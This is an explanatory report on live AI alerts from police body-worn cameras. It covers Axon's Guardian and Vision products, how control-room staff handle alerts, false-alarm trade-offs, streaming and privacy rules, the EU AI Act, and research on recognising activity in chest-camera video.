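# Live AI Alerts from Body-Worn Cameras and How Control-Room Staff Respond

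## How does live alerting from a body-worn camera work?

A body-worn camera is a small video recorder that a police officer, or sometimes a firefighter or prison officer, wears on the chest. Newer models can send video, sound and location over a mobile network during an incident. This live feed, called a stream, goes to a control room, where staff watch feeds, take calls and send help. American police forces often call theirs a real-time crime center. Live alerting adds software that produces alerts, which are messages that a defined kind of event, such as a fight or a fall, may be happening. The person who receives the alert, called the operator, decides how to respond.

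The first body-worn cameras recorded video only for later review. In the first evaluated programme, which police in Mesa, Phoenix and Rialto began in 2012, officers switched the camera on by hand and stored the video locally at the end of the day, according to the trade site Police1. *Body-Worn Cameras Audit*, by Cincinnati's city auditors (Sundararajan, Sherman and King, 2021), reports that police in the Ohio city first tested a live-streaming model, the Axon Body 3, in March 2019 and issued it to all designated officers in January 2020. About 955 officers had one by February 2021. The Daily Herald's *Axon rolls out the next level of police technology*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, put the rollout at 1,000 cameras, and Security Today's *Cincinnati Police Become First City To Install Body Cameras With Live-Streaming Capability* called it the first in an American city.

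Automated analysis of live video came last. In *Video Analysis for Body-worn Cameras in Law Enforcement*, Corso, Alahi and colleagues (2015) expected limited real-time detection within about five years. In its spring 2026 product cycle, Axon (2026) announced Axon Vision, which analyses live camera feeds and raises alerts for events such as fights and medical emergencies. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon Expands AI Capabilities to Enhance Real-Time Public Safety Response* describes the product in terms of fixed CCTV cameras.

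### Starting the camera and opening the stream

Motorola Solutions' 2024 sales document, *CommandCentral Aware for streaming video*, describes an imagined incident. An officer on the way to a domestic dispute turns on the in-car camera, which starts the body-worn camera. At the house the abuser attacks the officer, who presses the radio's emergency button while fending off the attack. A dispatcher sees the alert on a map, opens the stream, watches the struggle and calls the nearest unit, and an arrest follows when it arrives. Every step succeeds in this example, but in practice each can add delay or lose information.

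Axon and Motorola both let viewers open a body-worn camera's live stream only while the camera is recording. Until then the camera is buffering, which means it films continuously but keeps only the most recent footage. In Cincinnati, the camera adds 30 seconds of buffered video to each new recording. That video may help an investigator see how a fight began, but it doesn't give an operator a live picture before the recording starts. According to Axon's *Respond for the Web User Guide* (2025), a body-worn camera reports its position about every 10 seconds while recording but only every 15 minutes while buffering.

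Software on a server can't analyse pictures until the camera starts streaming them, but software inside the camera can work earlier. In 2020, GeekWire compared the Axon Body 3's gunshot detector, which starts a recording when it detects a shot, to the wake command of a smart speaker. Axon's guide still listed the detector as a beta test in August 2025.

Opening the live stream is separate from starting the recording, and products differ in who or what opens it. With Axon's equipment, a supervisor or another authorised viewer selects the camera on a map and opens its stream. The wearer can request this with a "Watch Me" button, which, according to Police Magazine, instantly notifies the people with access. With LensLock, another camera supplier, the officer starts the stream and supervisors can then join. Axis offers a setting that opens a stream whenever the wearer begins to record. *Streaming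 video from body-worn cameras*, an older trade article by O'Flaherty, mentions a camera then in development with a gyroscope that would detect an officer's fall and switch to live streaming.

Local rules narrow these possibilities further. The Cincinnati Police Department's *Body Worn Camera System* (2021) reserves streaming for emergencies, such as an active shooter or an officer who does not answer the radio. Only certain staff may open a stream, the camera must already be recording, and whoever opens the stream must write a report to the police chief afterwards. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had told the Washington Post that the cameras could be turned on remotely in an emergency, but he was probably describing what the equipment allowed, whereas the procedure governs what staff may do. Requiring the camera to be recording already protects officers less when they do not control the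 recording. Police Magazine reports that agencies can set the newer Axon Body 4 to start recording automatically when an officer is assigned to, or comes near, a high-priority call.

Under Cincinnati's rule, staff may open a stream only when they already have reason to think there is an emergency, so software on a server cannot be the first to flag one. For software to give the first alert, either streams would have to open routinely with each recording or the analysis would have to run on the camera itself.

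### What the mobile network costs

Axon, the vendor, says that once a stream is open, its delay is generally less than a second. That figure covers only transmission, not the time people take to notice an alert or reach the scene.

The live stream also shows less detail than the recording. Axon's default stream is 848 by 480 pixels, while the Axon Body 3 records in 1080p, normally 1,920 by 1,080, according to the Washington Post report. At those sizes, each streamed frame has about a fifth as many pixels as a recorded one. A small object in someone's hand may be clear in the recording but hard for the operator or any software to identify in the stream.

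Bandwidth limits live streaming at both the camera and the control room. Axon estimates that one streaming camera uses about 2 megabits per second and that a control room needs 10 megabits per second to receive about five streams, plus 2 for each additional stream. A hundred streams would therefore need roughly 200 megabits per second. Without enough bandwidth, streams start late, stall or fail. On earlier networks, according to O'Flaherty's article, one supplier's chief executive wanted at least 300 to 400 kilobits per second and lowered the picture quality to fit the available connection.

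Streaming also drains the battery. Axon estimates that it uses about an extra 10% of the charge every half-hour. An eight-hour shift of streaming would therefore use about 160% of a full charge on top of ordinary use, so a camera could not stream for the whole shift without recharging, even if the rules allowed it.

### Sensor triggers and content analysis

Two mechanisms can start the sequence that leads to an alert. One is a sensor trigger, which responds to a simple physical signal and doesn't need software to interpret a picture. In Cincinnati, a device on the holster sends a Bluetooth signal when the officer removes the gun, and a Taser does the same when the officer moves its safety switch to the firing position. The signal can start every camera within 30 to 100 feet, but the department has set it to start only the officer's own.

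Because the sensor is so simple, it detects that the gun has been removed but not why. An officer may have drawn it on an armed suspect or taken it out to store it. Designers can exclude some harmless cases in advance. For example, the Taser's beacon does not operate while the weapon is in function-test mode. A sensor trigger also does not detect an attack in which the officer never reaches for a weapon.

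Content analysis infers an event from the pictures or sound. Axon Vision works this way, and Axon's *Rethinking Vision* lists people counts, falls and perimeter breaches among the conditions it detects. Broadly, such software compares a series of video frames with patterns for a defined event and sends an alert when the match is strong enough. It could in principle detect a fight between two bystanders, which no holster sensor would register. Gunshot detection is also content analysis, because software has to tell a shot from other loud noises, although it can start a recording as a holster sensor does.

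The inference depends on what the camera captured. Corso and colleagues warned that body-worn video is shaky, that the lens may point at a nearby object or the ground, and that people block one another from view. Loud surroundings can drown out speech. Their paper is a decade old, so it is weak evidence of how accurate current software is, but better software still cannot recover an event that happened behind the wearer. Another second or two of video may help the software tell a shove from a fight, but waiting for it delays the alert.

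### From alert to response

The agency's settings determine what the operator sees. In Axon's system, an administrator can set each sensor signal to high-priority alert, general activity or off. A high-priority alert puts a banner across the top of the map and a red ring around the officer's marker. General activity appears only in the marker's details, where an operator has to look for it, and a signal set to off does not appear.

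The person who notices the alert may not have permission to open the video. The Austin Police Department's *Livestreaming* order lets dispatchers see the officer's location but allows only supervisors with direct command of the incident to stream the video. The department's later *Policy Revision Request* adds detectives but still excludes dispatchers. An official from Daytona Beach, Florida, explained that the city has a similar arrangement because its dispatchers are very busy and often short-staffed. According to Urgent Communications' *Police officials note significant benefits by livestreaming video from body-worn cameras*, supervisors there can instead receive an alert on a phone or computer when an officer draws a weapon. These restrictions protect the wearer's privacy and avoid distracting dispatchers, but they also add another person, and possibly a radio call, between the alert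 and the first look at the video.

Operators may not be able to verify an alert from the camera's video and map location. The picture can be dark or blocked, and the map shows only a circle that contains the camera, not its exact position. SecurityInfoWatch describes operators checking Axon Vision's alerts against nearby cameras. This suits a street with several fixed cameras, but inside a private house the officer's camera may be the only view.

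The operator then sends help, keeps watching, tries the radio or dismisses the alert. Axon says a person must review every Vision alert before anyone acts on it, and it also calls for a supervisor's sign-off on higher-impact alerts. These checks may prevent some mistaken responses, but they also delay help. In Axon's older Respond system, an agency can let staff mark alerts as false or resolved, with a comment if the agency wants one. An agency that leaves this feature off loses an easy way to count its false alerts.

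### Why nobody can watch every feed

Vendors justify automation by the number of cameras. Axon argues that with hundreds or thousands of them, it is "impossible to monitor every feed in real time". Research on fixed CCTV supports the idea that human attention is limited. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) describes a 1973 experiment by Tickner and Poulton in which people watched feeds from a prison for suspicious events. They detected 83% of the events on four monitors and 84% on nine, but only 64% on sixteen. The paper also cites a survey of eleven CCTV control rooms that found between 27 and 520 cameras per operator.

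One study recorded where two police operators in Dundee, Scotland, looked during real shifts. The control room received about 100 feeds and showed them on a wall of 47 monitors, and each operator also had a single screen for one selected camera. Both spent more than 90% of their time looking at that single screen. They chose cameras by place and hour, for example nightclubs at night. The sample was very small, with only two people observed in 15-minute sessions. Still, choosing cameras by place would be harder with body-worn cameras, because they move with the officers.

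Watching all body-worn video live in a city like Cincinnati would take roughly seven operators on duty at all times, doing nothing else, if each watched nine feeds. Corso and colleagues cite an early estimate of three hours of video per officer per day. If half of the 955 equipped officers worked on a given day, they would record about 1,430 hours, which averages to about 60 cameras recording at any moment.

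None of this shows that software would watch the feeds well. Operators can also cut sixty feeds down to a few without content analysis, because a drawn weapon or a press of the "Watch Me" button signals which camera to open. The case for content analysis is stronger in emergencies where the officer can't draw a weapon or press the button.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers who study warnings sort any alerting system's results into four outcomes. The numbers in the table come from a 2007 laboratory experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots steered while an imperfect system warned them of aircraft on a collision course.

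| | Event is happening | No such event |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit (36) | False alarm (10) |
| **No alert** | Miss (10) | Correct silence (24) |

The base rate is how often the event occurs in the material analyzed. Here 46 of 80 aircraft were on a conflicting course, a base rate of 58%. Precision is the share of alerts that are true. Here 36 of 46 alerts were true, a precision of 78%. Patrol video would contain fights and falls far less often, and a lower base rate lowers precision if the software is otherwise equally good.

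The system sends an alert when the strength of the evidence reaches a threshold set by its designers. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered it in a second experiment, misses fell from 10 to 4 and false alarms rose from 10 to 16. Designers usually prefer a low threshold because they assume that missing an emergency is worse than checking a false alarm.

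Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* provides two terms for how an operator responds to the system. Compliance means acting on an alert, for instance by opening the stream when the banner appears. Reliance means assuming that all is well when there is no alert. A dispatcher who turns to other calls because the map shows no red rings is relying on the system, and if the software has missed an attack, nobody may be looking at that officer's camera.

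## Which systems exist, and what limits their use?

By November 2026, Axon was selling software that analyses what a police body-worn camera is recording and alerts the control room to a possible conflict. Most other live alerts still came from fixed cameras, buttons or simple sensors. Axon has two content-analysis products, Guardian and Vision, and announced both without giving false-alarm or miss rates.

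| System | Input | What raises the alert | Who receives it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon Guardian, Escalation Detection | Body-worn camera while recording | Signs of possible conflict | Control room | On sale; no accuracy figure at launch |
| Axon Guardian, Approach Alert | In-car system | Door of a stopped vehicle opens | The officer | On sale; no accuracy figure at launch |
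| Axon Vision | Camera feeds the agency chooses | Fights, unresponsive people, fires, unauthorised entry | Control room | Sale planned for early in the fourth quarter; benchmarks in development |
| Axon holster and Taser signals | Sensor on the weapon or holster | Officer draws or arms the weapon | Control room | In use |
| Axon gunshot detector | Sound at the camera | Gunshot | Starts a recording | Still a beta test in August 2025 |
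| Motorola V700 camera | Emergency button | Officer presses it | Dispatchers and crime center | In use in Lafayette Parish, Louisiana |
| Axon Body Workforce Mini | Panic button | Shop or hospital worker presses it | Supervisors | Sale planned for mid-2026 |
| Edmonton face matching | Body-worn camera | Face resembles one on a watch list | Reviewers, afterwards | Trial in December 2025 |

### Guardian listens to body-worn cameras

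When Axon (2026) introduced its Body 5 camera in October 2026, it announced Guardian, a group of functions meant to warn of danger during an incident. One of them, Escalation Detection, runs while an officer's Body 4 or Body 5 is recording and sends an alert to Fusus, Axon's control-room software, if it detects a possible conflict. A member of staff then watches the stream and decides whether the officer needs help. Axon gave no release date in October, but reported in its 5 November letter to shareholders that Guardian had become generally available (Axon, 2026). Agencies can therefore buy it, though this doesn't show how many have switched it on.

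Agencies that already have the Body 4 don't need new cameras for Escalation Detection. Axon says the Body 5 has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, which will let more functions run on the camera. The company did not say in its announcement whether Escalation Detection runs on the camera or on a server. Running it on a server would require a stream from every recording.

Guardian may analyze speech rather than video. Axon's *Audio Alerts Feedback Insights*, an undated document for customers, describes Guardian Audio Alerts, which monitors body-worn camera audio and notifies the crime center when a situation may be escalating. This is probably Escalation Detection under another name, although Axon does not say so. The software transcribes speech and bases the alert on a short piece of the transcript. Such a system could still work when the lens is covered or pointing at the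 ground, but it would have little to analyze if an attacker said nothing. It might also raise an alert for a heated argument that would not have turned violent.

It is hard to say when an alert of this kind is false because "escalating", unlike a fall, is a judgement about what may come next. If a driver shouts at an officer for two minutes and then calms down, the alert may have been wrong, or the officer may have talked the driver out of a fight. To measure Guardian's precision, a tester would first have to choose an event that people can check, such as physical contact within five minutes of the alert.

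Axon's own feedback scheme is too loose for that purpose. Staff can give an alert a thumbs up if it was helpful or appropriate, and a thumbs down if it was unhelpful or did not reflect the situation. They might give a correct alert a thumbs down because three other officers had already arrived. They also rate only the alerts they receive, so attacks that the software missed are not counted. The ratings could still help Axon find common mistakes, such as alerts triggered by a phrase that officers use as a joke.

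To retrain the software, Axon takes the transcript snippet behind each rated alert and replaces names, places and phone numbers with invented ones. It then creates artificial examples with a similar structure. Axon says it deletes temporary copies within six hours and does not review or store the raw audio or video for this purpose. It also says the feedback is not an evaluation of the officer's performance.

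Guardian's other announced function, Approach Alert, has a much clearer event to detect. When the door of a stopped vehicle opens, the in-car system warns the officer through its display and the body-worn camera. The warning goes straight to the person in danger, so no one in a control room has to notice it, open a stream and make a radio call. The alert could still be a nuisance if it went off every time a passenger got out of a car.

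### Vision appears to be for fixed cameras

Axon's original press release for Vision, issued on 7 April 2026, presents it as a way to cope with the millions of CCTV cameras in the United States. The release mentions body-worn cameras only as a source of more footage for agencies to manage and as the first devices to carry Axon Assistant, a voice-operated helper for officers (Axon, 2026).

Other Axon pages use broader terms. One says that Vision analyses "live camera feeds", while Axon elsewhere refers to "connected camera feeds". Vision runs inside Fusus, which can receive body-worn streams. Axon's *Collaborate to make informed decisions* lists body-worn cameras among the devices that Fusus connects, and Axon product manager Charley Moore described Fusus the same way in a February talk, summarised in Stanford CodeX's *Charley Moore* (2026). However, the fact that Fusus can show a body-worn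 stream does not establish that Vision can detect a fight in it.

These documents neither confirm nor rule out that Vision can analyse body-worn streams. According to Axon's *See what matters sooner*, each agency chooses which cameras Vision analyses, and these could include body-worn cameras. However, Axon launched a separate product for body-worn cameras six months later, which suggests that it did not expect Vision to cover them. Until Axon says otherwise, it is safest to assume that Vision is for fixed cameras. Any accuracy figure Axon publishes for Vision would then need separate testing on video from a moving chest camera.

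An agency that buys Vision chooses which events it should detect, from options that include fights, unresponsive people, fires, vehicle collisions and unauthorised entry. An alert appears in Fusus with live video and a location. When a detection is less certain, trained reviewers check it before it reaches the operational team. This should reduce false alarms for operators, but it delays the cases that are hardest to interpret, which could include a real fight in poor light.

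Axon says Vision does not identify people, score their risk or predict what they will do. Axon also says it will not release a detector unless it can clearly define and validate the signal. Its description of Guardian is less strict, because Guardian is meant to flag possible conflict before it becomes serious. That difference may be justified, since an alert is less useful to an officer if it arrives only after violence has started, but it means Axon's assurances about Vision do not automatically apply to Guardian.

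Axon planned field trials of Vision from mid-2026 and general availability early in the fourth quarter. It chose businesses as the first settings because their surroundings are more predictable and mistakes there are less serious. Groundlight, an imaging company that later joined Axon, had already tried the approach in shops and other businesses. Axon's account of Vision's development does not include results from that work. Axon says it is still developing performance benchmarks with its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, an outside group that advises it on new products.

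Vision is also intended for prisons, where a typical use would be spotting early signs of a fight or medical emergency. Prison staff have more fixed cameras to check an alert against than a patrol officer in someone's home, so success in prisons would not show that the same checks work on patrol.

State prison systems are also buying products that could carry live alerts. In the third quarter of 2026, Axon reported a $258 million corrections contract for more body-worn cameras and its AI Era Plan, the subscription that includes Guardian. Another corrections contract, worth $115 million, covered the plan and Fusus. These contracts don't show that prison officers' cameras were already sending alerts, because Axon listed both as orders won during the quarter and made Guardian generally available only afterwards.

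### The control-room software

Hundreds of American police departments have a real-time crime center, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026). Just over 100 agencies used the control-room software Fusus in 2024, when Axon bought its maker, and Axon told NPR that the number had since more than doubled. These figures measure the spread of control-room software, but an agency can use Fusus to combine its camera feeds without using content analysis to produce alerts.

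Fusus appeals to police mainly because it puts everything in one place. Benjamin Weir, a captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that analysts could otherwise face 40 different systems. Fusus can also show alerts from other companies' software. Axon lists weapons detection from ZeroEyes and analysis built into Bosch and Axis cameras. It also offers a tool that classifies what is in an image and looks for matches across connected cameras. An operator may receive messages from several detectors on one screen, each with its own definition of an event and its own error rate. Combining them saves time but could also make a weak detector look as trustworthy as a good one.

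In public transport, too, the better-known work on live alerts uses fixed cameras. Transport for London tested one such system at Willesden Green Underground station in 2022 and 2023, using the station's existing CCTV. Unlike the view from a fixed camera, the background in body-worn footage changes whenever the wearer turns.

### Buttons, falls and gunshots

Axon sells its older alerts in two tiers. The basic service, Respond, provides alerts and live locations. The broader package, Respond+, adds live streaming, automatic activation and the "Watch Me" button. A control room with only the basic service could learn that an officer had drawn a gun, and where, but could not watch live video to see why.

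With the Body 4, staff watching the stream can also talk to the wearer through the camera. Axon said when it announced the model that this would keep the radio free for other uses. It also gives operators another way to check an alert, by asking the officer what is happening. But an officer who is fighting may not be able to answer, and a suspect who hears the voice could realize that help is coming.

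Drawn-weapon signals are the most established of the sensor triggers on Axon's cameras. An alert for a fallen officer is harder to get right, even though the sensor is equally simple. These alerts usually detect that the wearer has been lying down or has stopped moving. Utility, an American camera supplier, has marketed an "officer down" alert for its BodyWorn camera that works this way. But an officer might also lie down to take cover or look under a car, and an officer beaten while standing would not trigger the alert. A short countdown that the wearer can cancel would remove some false alarms but delay real alerts by a few seconds.

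Control rooms can receive gunshot alerts from fixed sensors around a city, which can send them to Fusus, or from Axon's detector, which uses sound picked up by an officer's body-worn camera. The camera shows which officer is close to the noise. However, it cannot cover a street with no officer in it, and an officer at a shooting range would need some way to switch the detector off. Evidence on how well fixed sensors work does not show how well a microphone worn by a moving officer would work.

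Outside policing, Axon is selling the panic button to shops and hospitals. The Body Workforce Mini, which Axon (2025) announced for release by mid-2026, weighs less than 100 grams. Pressing its button alerts supervisors, opens a two-way voice link and can start a stream. The alerts go to Fusus, and an employer can share them with the police. Axon cited a study by Adrian Beck, of the University of Leicester, in which retailers using body-worn cameras had an average of 37% fewer incidents of violence and verbal abuse. That study concerned the use of the cameras in general, so it doesn't show that live alerts caused any of the fall. People may behave better when they see a camera.

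### The struggle in Lafayette Parish

Motorola Solutions' *Body Camera Video Streaming Provides Safety at LPSO* describes how the sheriff's office in Lafayette Parish, Louisiana, uses 160 of the company's V700 cameras. About 140 are for deputies and 20 for officers in schools. When a deputy or school officer presses the emergency button, the camera starts recording, and the dispatchers and the crime center receive an alert. A dispatcher can then talk to the officer by radio while someone in the crime center watches the video.

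Captain Jack Lightfoot was showing visitors around the crime center when a driver began fighting an officer during a traffic stop. The officer's collar microphone was moving around in the struggle, and he could not call for backup. Staff saw the fight through his camera and called for help.

This is good evidence that a live stream can reveal an emergency when the radio fails, but weaker evidence for alerts, because the account includes no alert. Staff at the center open streams for critical alerts and calls for service, so they may have been watching this stop because of the call. They may also have been more attentive than usual because the captain was there with visitors. Motorola chose the story to promote its product and does not report how many fights went unseen.

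An officer who cannot reach his microphone may not be able to reach an emergency button either. Motorola's more recent AI features for officers' cameras would not fill that gap, because they have a different purpose. *More Than Just a Body Camera* describes transcription and help with collecting evidence for Motorola's SVX, a combined camera and radio microphone, and gives a transcription accuracy of over 90%. That figure does not measure how often an alert about a fight would be correct, but transcription errors would matter to any system that looked for danger in what people say.

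### Edmonton's test of face matching

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body-worn cameras with software that looked for the faces of about 7,000 people. Police had flagged 6,341 of them for reasons such as violence, weapons or a risk of escape, and another 724 had at least one serious criminal warrant, the Associated Press reported that month. About 50 officers took part, only in daylight, and the police planned to end the test by the end of the month.

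The officers received no live alerts. Staff were to study the matches later at the station, so a false match could not lead an officer to stop the wrong person during the trial. This was a sensible way to test the matching, but it could not show how officers would respond to an alert that someone dangerous was nearby. Kurt Martin, an acting superintendent, said the police might use the technology to give such alerts in future.

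Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of Axon's ethics board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or outside scrutiny. In 2019 the board had persuaded Axon not to put face matching on its cameras. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment of the privacy risks only on the day they announced the trial, so her office could not review it beforehand.

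The police replied that the purpose was to protect officers. They said the software should look for matches only when an officer was investigating something or answering a call, not while walking through a crowd. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called the trial early field research, not a product launch. These accounts date from the trial's first days, before it could have produced results.

Friedman's objection has some merit because the police could have tested much of the matching on recorded video with volunteers. A street trial adds realistic cold, distance and movement, but it also scans people who have no connection to the watch list and never agreed to take part. However, if the police eventually want to use the software on patrol, testing it without live alerts is much safer than finding its faults during real stops.

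The idea is attracting interest in the United States. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) opens with an imagined scene in which a voice alerts an officer at a county fair to a possible match for a missing 15-year-old girl. Many people would find that use easier to accept than checking faces against a list of 7,000 people with police warnings. The software would still have to examine the faces of other children at the fair to find her.

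### Rules on opening streams and tracking people

The companies themselves set many of the limits on these products. Vision does not recognise faces because Axon chose to leave that feature out. A company's decision is weaker protection than a law because the company can reverse it. Axon rejected face matching on body-worn cameras in 2019 but was testing it in Edmonton six years later.

Local streaming rules such as Cincinnati's are more binding on staff, but they mostly cover people opening a stream. Cincinnati requires an emergency before staff open one, and a Guardian alert could meet that requirement. The city's procedure does not settle whether software may first listen to every recording to find emergencies. That would go further than letting a supervisor watch one officer for a few minutes.

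Notifying the wearer is difficult for the same reason. A light or tone could alert an officer that someone has opened the stream, but by then Guardian may have been analysing the conversation since the recording began. To keep officers informed, an agency would have to tell them about the analysis itself, perhaps when it issued the camera. Members of the public would need some notice too. The Workforce Mini's front lights show recording and panic states, but a recording light doesn't show that software is interpreting what people say.

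Remote activation needs its own limit because it can turn a camera into a listening device without the wearer choosing it. Cincinnati's rule that the camera must already be recording prevents this. An agency with such a rule could make a narrow exception for when an officer presses the emergency button, as Lafayette Parish does, because the officer is asking for help.

Gaitán's *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an independent audit of Seattle's real-time crime center recommended requiring police to get a warrant before using the center to track people. The auditors also recommended a public dashboard showing how police use the system. They found that some practices for protecting privacy and keeping data relied on informal procedures rather than written rules.

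A warrant requirement would probably have little effect on the first response to an officer in trouble, because watching a fight to decide whether to send help is not tracking someone. It could matter if the attacker then ran away and an operator followed him from camera to camera across the city. The rule's drafters would need to decide whether an emergency allowed that without a judge's approval. The recommendations would bind Seattle's police only if the city or the department adopted them.

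The case for such controls is that surveillance used to take more of officers' time. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice told NPR that officers once had to follow someone in person or sit outside a building, which limited how often they did it. Police interviewed for the same report said the benefits in solving and preventing crime outweighed the privacy concerns. Both views can be right about a system like Fusus, which may help police find a man who has shot an officer, as it did in Greenville County, South Carolina, and also make it easy to follow people for much weaker reasons. A warrant rule is meant to preserve the first use while limiting the second.

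### What European law allows software to infer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education since February 2025, unless the purpose is medical or related to safety. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Because a police officer on patrol is at work, software that inferred fear from the officer's voice would need to fit the medical or safety exception.

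An alert meant to get help to an officer under attack has a strong claim to the safety exception. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret safety as the protection of life and health, which would exclude a shop that monitored its staff's emotions to prevent theft. A police supervisor who used the same voice analysis to find out which officers lose their temper would also struggle to rely on the exception. Whether it applies therefore depends largely on what the agency does with the output after the emergency.

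The ban would not cover every alert about conflict. Software can detect a punch or a fall by recognising a movement, without inferring what anyone feels. The Commission's guidelines also exclude from the ban systems that infer emotion from written text alone, because text is not biometric data. Guardian may therefore fall outside the ban if it uses only the words in a transcript. A version that also analysed tone of voice might fall within it, even if it sent the operator an identical message.

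The Act bans police from using live face matching in public places, with a few exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims or missing people, respond to a specific and imminent threat to life, or look for suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an urgent case, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

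The search for the missing girl at the county fair could qualify under these rules if the police had approval. Edmonton's broad list would be much harder to justify as a live system, because a past warning for violence does not by itself show an imminent threat. A match made on the street could fall under the ban even if nobody looked at it until the end of the shift, because the Act's test is whether the system captures, compares and identifies faces without significant delay.

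## What can software recognise in video from a moving chest camera?

Software can usually tell from an officer's chest camera whether the officer is standing still or sitting in a car. It is less reliable at recognising walking and running, and there is little evidence on how well it detects fights, weapons or falls in chest-camera video. Researchers have tested software on real police footage from Los Angeles, Chicago and Rochester, New York, but they used recordings rather than live streams.

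*An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (Plizzari, Goletto and colleagues, 2023) imagines a future police officer named Judy, whose wearable device alerts headquarters to danger or unusual events. Three years later, Axon was selling Guardian for much the same purpose. Axon announced Guardian without accuracy figures, so academic tests on police footage are a better public guide to what such software might detect.

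### Why worn cameras are harder than fixed ones

When a camera is fixed, the background stays still, so software can find people and vehicles by looking for the parts of the picture that change. On a chest camera the background moves too, so the software first has to separate the camera's movement from that of people and vehicles. A mistake at that stage can make a parked car appear to move.

A body-worn camera also doesn't show its wearer. If someone punches an officer, a camera across the street may show two people and a raised arm, while the officer's own camera may show a jacket at close range and then the sky. Software trained to detect fights on street-camera footage would have had few examples of the second view. If the officer falls, the body-worn video shows the room tilting rather than a person on the floor.

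An arm, a steering wheel or another person can block the lens. In *Semi-Supervised First-Person Activity Recognition in Body-Worn Video*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) labelled the camera as obscured for 2.8% of their Los Angeles footage, or about 26 minutes of 15 hours. In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) asked two people to review 500 half-minute clips from Rochester police cameras. One could not assess 34 clips and the other 23, because the view was blocked or too dark, or the camera was badly aimed. The share of blocked footage may well be higher during a struggle, when another person's body is against the camera.

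Light can change within a second when an officer leaves a dark hallway or switches on a torch. Much police video comes from night shifts, and wide fish-eye lenses distort the picture. Meng, Sánchez and colleagues (2018), in *Ego-motion Classification for Body-worn Videos*, found that these conditions made it hard even for researchers to label what an officer was doing. Software trained on those labels can learn their mistakes.

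Compression removes more detail before a live stream reaches the control room. It saves data partly by storing only what has changed since the previous frame. With a fixed camera, that may be one pedestrian, but nearly everything changes when the camera itself moves, so the same mobile connection carries a blurrier picture. Small objects lose the most detail. With a 120-degree lens, a 20-centimetre pistol five metres away would be only about 16 pixels long in Axon's default stream, even before compression.

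### Working out what the wearer is doing

One of the older methods uses the camera's movement to recognise what the wearer is doing. For each pair of consecutive frames, Meng and colleagues' software estimated how much the picture had moved sideways and vertically, rotated and zoomed. It then looked for a rhythm in each of these movements over five seconds, because running shakes a camera faster than walking does. This produced eight numbers for each pair of frames. The researchers labelled 10% of the frames by hand, and the software gave the remaining frames the labels of those with similar numbers.

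The method did well in two small tests. It correctly classified 89% of a staged four-minute video in which someone wearing a head camera repeated nine actions, such as jumping and looking up. It scored 90% on a real eight-minute clip from the Los Angeles Police Department of officers searching a room in an apartment building. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the officer wearing the camera spent much of the clip standing or moving slowly. The method recognised only 35% of the frames in which that officer was going downstairs.

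Chen and colleagues, two of whom were on the earlier team, ran the same software on 100 Los Angeles police videos. Its overall accuracy fell to 65%. The officers were standing still in 63% of this footage, so a program that labelled all of it "standing still" would have been almost as accurate.

Chen and colleagues improved on this by recording where in the picture the movement happened. They divided each frame into a grid of 144 cells and counted movement in eight directions within each cell. When an officer is driving, only the view through the windscreen moves, whereas walking moves the whole picture. The new method raised overall accuracy to 88%. The table gives its results for six of the 14 activities. Recall is the share of each activity that the software found.

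| What the officer was doing | Share of footage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 62.6% | 89% | 95% |
| Sitting in a stationary car | 16.8% | 94% | 90% |
| Walking | 9.0% | 71% | 59% |
| Standing at a car window | 0.6% | 71% | 45% |
| Leaving the driver's seat | 0.4% | 50% | 21% |
| Running | 0.3% | 76% | 53% |

Running matters most for alerts because it could mean a chase. The software missed nearly half of the running, but the test scored each fifth of a second separately rather than each chase as a whole. An alert could still go out for every chase if the software recognised half of each one, but operators would miss many chases if it recognised some in full and others not at all. The recall figure would be the same in both cases, and the whole set contained only about three minutes of running.

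The scores probably also overstate how well the method would work on new footage. The researchers took their hand-labelled examples at random from the same videos they tested, so a moment of running often had a labelled example from within a second or two. Footage of a new officer on a new street would have no such examples. In a test on 65 hours of other first-person video, the researchers kept training and test recordings separate. Average recall was 82% across seven long-lasting activities, none of them a short burst of running, but only 47% for standing.

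Labelling a tenth of all footage isn't practical for a large force. Meng and colleagues reported that Los Angeles police expected to record more than 200,000 hours a year, so someone would have to label more than 20,000 hours of it. They suggested labelling a few videos thoroughly and reusing those labels elsewhere, but did not show that this would work across different officers and places.

Speed was less of a problem. Chen and colleagues' software classified each 100-minute batch in about two minutes, after a separate step to extract the movement. However, to decide what was happening at any point, it compared moments across the whole batch, including later footage that a live system would not have.

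Motion sensors may be better at detecting some of these activities. Meng and colleagues suggested using an accelerometer to measure the wearer's movement, and Corso and colleagues recommended putting motion sensors in body-worn cameras. These sensors work in the dark and when the lens is covered. Like a holster sensor, though, they would detect an action but not the reason for it, which content analysis might supply.

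### Comparing video with what is normal

Another approach is to learn what a camera usually films and flag departures from it. In *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision*, Idrees, Shah and Surette (2018) described a version they were developing for fixed police cameras. The software divides long video into short clips and compares the appearance and movement in each with a "dictionary" of earlier clips. It flags any clip without a match, then adds that clip to the dictionary if it turns out to be normal.

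This approach doesn't need examples of the events police want to find, which is an advantage for rare crimes. A street camera might film one murderous assault in its lifetime. But the software needs to keep learning, because a street that is crowded at noon and empty at midnight can be normal at both times. Idrees and colleagues planned a separate model of normality for each camera, since behaviour that is ordinary in one place may be strange in another.

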